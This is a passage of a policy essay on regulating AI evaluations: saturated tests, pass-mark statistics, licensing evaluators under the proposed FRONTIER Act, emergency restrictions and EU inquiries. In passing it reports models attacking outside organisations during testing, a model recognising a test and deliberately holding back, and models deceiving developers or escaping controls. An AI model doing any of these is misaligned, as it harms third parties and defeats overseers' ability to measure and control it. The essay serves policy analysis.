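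| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Publish a framework and results; the largest developers also need a licensed evaluator | Yes, for the largest developers |

To know whether a published score is sound, an outsider needs both a standard for the test and access to the evidence. Europe regulates the quality of tests, but developers share most of the evidence only with the regulator. The American states make more of the evidence public but set no standard for it.

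The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act would assess whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework, so a developer could pass even if that framework relied on a benchmark with a faulty answer key.

### How developers decided in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required further protection for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In its published assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for this ability. Those tests could therefore no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

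Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that, with better tools, the model could replace such a researcher within three months. This is weak evidence, because even if the 16 had been a random sample, their answers would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 17% of all staff disagreeing (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. However, people who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a short test misses.

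Anthropic disclosed both the saturated tests and the survey, so outsiders could see where it had relied on judgment instead of measurement. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work. It would have had to do this for a model above the threshold, so the uncertain classification mattered less.

OpenAI faced a similar problem in the same month with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definite proof that the model had reached the "High" level for cybersecurity in its framework, but it applied the safeguards for that level. This is a sensible way to handle an unclear result when the safeguards are practical, but it works less well when the only safeguard left is to withhold the model.

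The evidence was much clearer for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations that could use the model for defence. A restriction is often easier to justify than a release, because it is easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

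### A limit of ten in fifty

Suppose a regulator wants to keep out models that would succeed on more than 20% of a class of dangerous tasks. It tests a model on 50 of these tasks and treats it as safe if it succeeds on at most 10. A model with a true success rate of 25% should fail this test, but it will sometimes succeed on 10 or fewer of the 50 tasks and be treated as safe.

If the results are independent, the chance of exactly k successes is C(50, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁵⁰⁻ᵏ. Adding this up for k from 0 to 10 gives a 26% chance that the model counts as safe under the rule.

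The regulator can add tasks or leave a safety margin by lowering the limit. A margin also stops more models that are actually below 20%, as the last column shows:

| Rule | Chance that a model with a true rate of 25% passes | Chance that a model with a true rate of 15% passes |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 of 50 tasks | 26% | 88% |
| At most 5 of 50 tasks | 0.7% | 22% |
| At most 40 of 200 tasks | 6% | 98% |
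| At most 30 of 200 tasks | under 0.1% | 55% |

On a 50-task test, a limit of 5 is the highest that gives a model with a true rate of exactly 20% less than a 5% chance of passing. But nearly four out of five models with a true rate of 15% would also fail. With 200 tasks, the regulator can keep the 20% model's chance of passing below 5% and still pass more than half of the 15% models.

Whether repeating the same 50 tasks helps depends on how much the model's results vary between attempts. If every attempt at every task has an independent 25% chance of success, averaging five runs cuts the chance of a wrong pass from 26% to about 4%. If the model always solves the same tasks and always fails the others, repeats don't change that chance, because the error comes from which tasks were chosen. Results on τ-bench showed that real agents fall between these two cases.

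The rule also has to state which runs count. If a developer could take the test three times, with new tasks each time, and report only the best result, the 25% model would pass 60% of the time. A limit for single attempts may also be far too generous, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent 25% chance of success, five attempts produce at least one success on 76% of the tasks.

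When a test understates what a model can do, adding tasks can make the model more likely to pass wrongly. Suppose the testers' prompt gets a score of 15%, but a better prompt would get 25%. The last column then gives the model's chance of passing, which is 88% with 50 tasks and 98% with 200. The same happens if a broken test environment blocks some of the tasks, if the model recognises the test and holds back, or if users later get a version with better tools.

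Statistics also cannot show that 20% is a safe limit. A model that solves only one task out of 50 could still be dangerous if that task is the hardest step in making a weapon. To choose a limit, a regulator needs an account of how success on the tasks would lead to harm, and people can reasonably disagree about that account.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

Even if a law can't fix every detail of a test, it can control who does the testing. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require each developer with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

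An applicant for a licence would have to describe its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explain how it would keep them up to date. Officials could grant the licence only if they found every part of this plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. They would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. They would also have to revoke it if a model the organisation had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the organisation had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

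The bill thus gives evaluators a strong reason to report faults. The standard they must verify is less clear, because the bill defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No benchmark provides that comparison, so even a licensed evaluator would have to use considerable judgment.

A smaller provision could help outsiders more directly by requiring developers to provide machine-readable summaries, which would make the developers' claims easier to check. Every Eval Ever already offers a format for much of this information.

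OpenAI supports requiring outside reviews of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has circulated a different draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Under that draft, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). They would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk of a major catastrophe.

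The draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and doesn't let the department set any. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. That rule is necessary, but an evaluator that finds too many faults may still not get next year's contract.

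There are serious arguments against licensing evaluators. Few organisations can test leading models, and a slow licensing process could leave even fewer. Officials might approve a method that looks rigorous and then keep it after better ones appear. A government could also favour evaluators that share its politics, or use them to pressure a company it dislikes.

But this case doesn't justify a bill with no standards at all. In its own policy proposal, Anthropic asks governments and industry to set them. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, told critics that the draft left out some of what the company wants and that Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states keep a role in setting evaluator standards. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this response in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and calls it better than a defence of the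 original but still unacceptable.

Licensing would be most useful for checking evaluators' independence, skill and access, which officials can assess without choosing benchmarks. It would not prevent honest mistakes such as Singapore's low GSM8K score, so the law could also require a second evaluator for the most important claims.

### Who acts when a test is unclear

The two American proposals also differ on what happens when the evidence is incomplete. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it.

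Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that one critic noted the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

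Cimino argues that the power to stop a model is substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse, and that courts can act quickly in an emergency. Mowshowitz replies that some AI accidents could be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to act first and argue afterwards. Citing Anthropic's model Fable 5, he adds that the government already does this, but without a proper procedure.

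If a test result is unclear, one bill leaves the model in use and the other lets officials stop it for a few weeks. A short restriction suits unclear evidence better because evaluators could use the time to check the logs and run more tasks. The case for a restriction weakens if officials can keep renewing it without new evidence. The FRONTIER Act limits a final order to 90 days and requires a new finding for each renewal.

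### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first big test of the Commission's new powers concerns how companies run their evaluations, not the scores they report. It follows incidents during testing in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources say the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

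The AI Act may provide no power to act on either incident, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

That argument has some merit. The Act's exemption for testing before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies had not meant to test in the real world, but their agents reached real organisations and attacked them. If the exemption still applied, a developer's most dangerous experiments could fall outside the law because they happened before release. However, a very broad reading of the Act could discourage companies from running hard tests or disclosing what went wrong.

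Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would also assess risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and large developers would have to send the government a summary of these risks, normally every three months. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the Act counts this as a serious incident only if it happens "outside a designed evaluation". Loss of control is a separate category, so a model's escape from a test could still count as a serious incident.

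### How far to rely on tests

Manheim defends using imperfect tests now. Trusting an evaluation completely is a mistake, but so is ignoring it, which he argues usually leaves policymakers with no evidence at all. People often learn more from the first rough measurement of an ability than from any later refinement. Tests also improve through use. The government institutes, for example, found their extraction and output-limit problems by running GSM8K.

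He also argues that a result is valuable only if it can change what somebody does, so a law or company framework has to specify what follows from it. Many current rules fail to meet this condition. If a rule only requires a score to be published, customers and journalists are left to decide what to do about it.

Others would settle the standards of measurement first. Once a law requires a test, an error in the test affects every model. The 10-of-50 rule looks precise, but about a quarter of the time it passes a model that should fail. Lawmakers may be slow to correct the rule once companies have built their plans around it. Members of the international testing network agree that evaluations need clear objectives and stated uncertainty. But according to UK AISI, they have not agreed on how to test whole AI systems or how flexible report templates should be.

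This is a good argument against writing a particular benchmark or pass mark into law, but a weaker one against requiring tests, because models keep improving while experts work on the standards. A law can require developers to report their settings, error margins and failed runs now, and leave the choice of tests to rules that officials can update. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would have officials review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year.

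A third group would rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring, incident reports and liability. No test can cover every way millions of people will use a model. Monitoring shows how models behave in real use, which matters more as they get better at recognising tests. Developers know more about their models than any regulator, and liability for harm gives them a reason to look for dangers that no benchmark covers.

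Monitoring, liability and incident reporting also have gaps. A company can monitor its own service, but once it publishes a model's weights, it can't see what people do with them. Victims who sue may be unable to prove that a model contributed to an attack, and liability deters a company only up to the value of its assets. Compensation is also little use after a disaster that kills thousands. Incident reports can help protect people from later incidents, but they come too late for the first victims.

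How much a test should count depends on whether people can correct a mistake. For a chatbot that sometimes gives wrong refund advice, a short test followed by close monitoring is reasonable, because the company can fix the fault and repay the customers. If a model could help someone with biological weapons, the developer has to test it before release and should not rely on a passed test as the only protection. The developer could first release the model to a small group, keep safeguards that work even if the test was wrong, and widen access only after outsiders have checked the logs.
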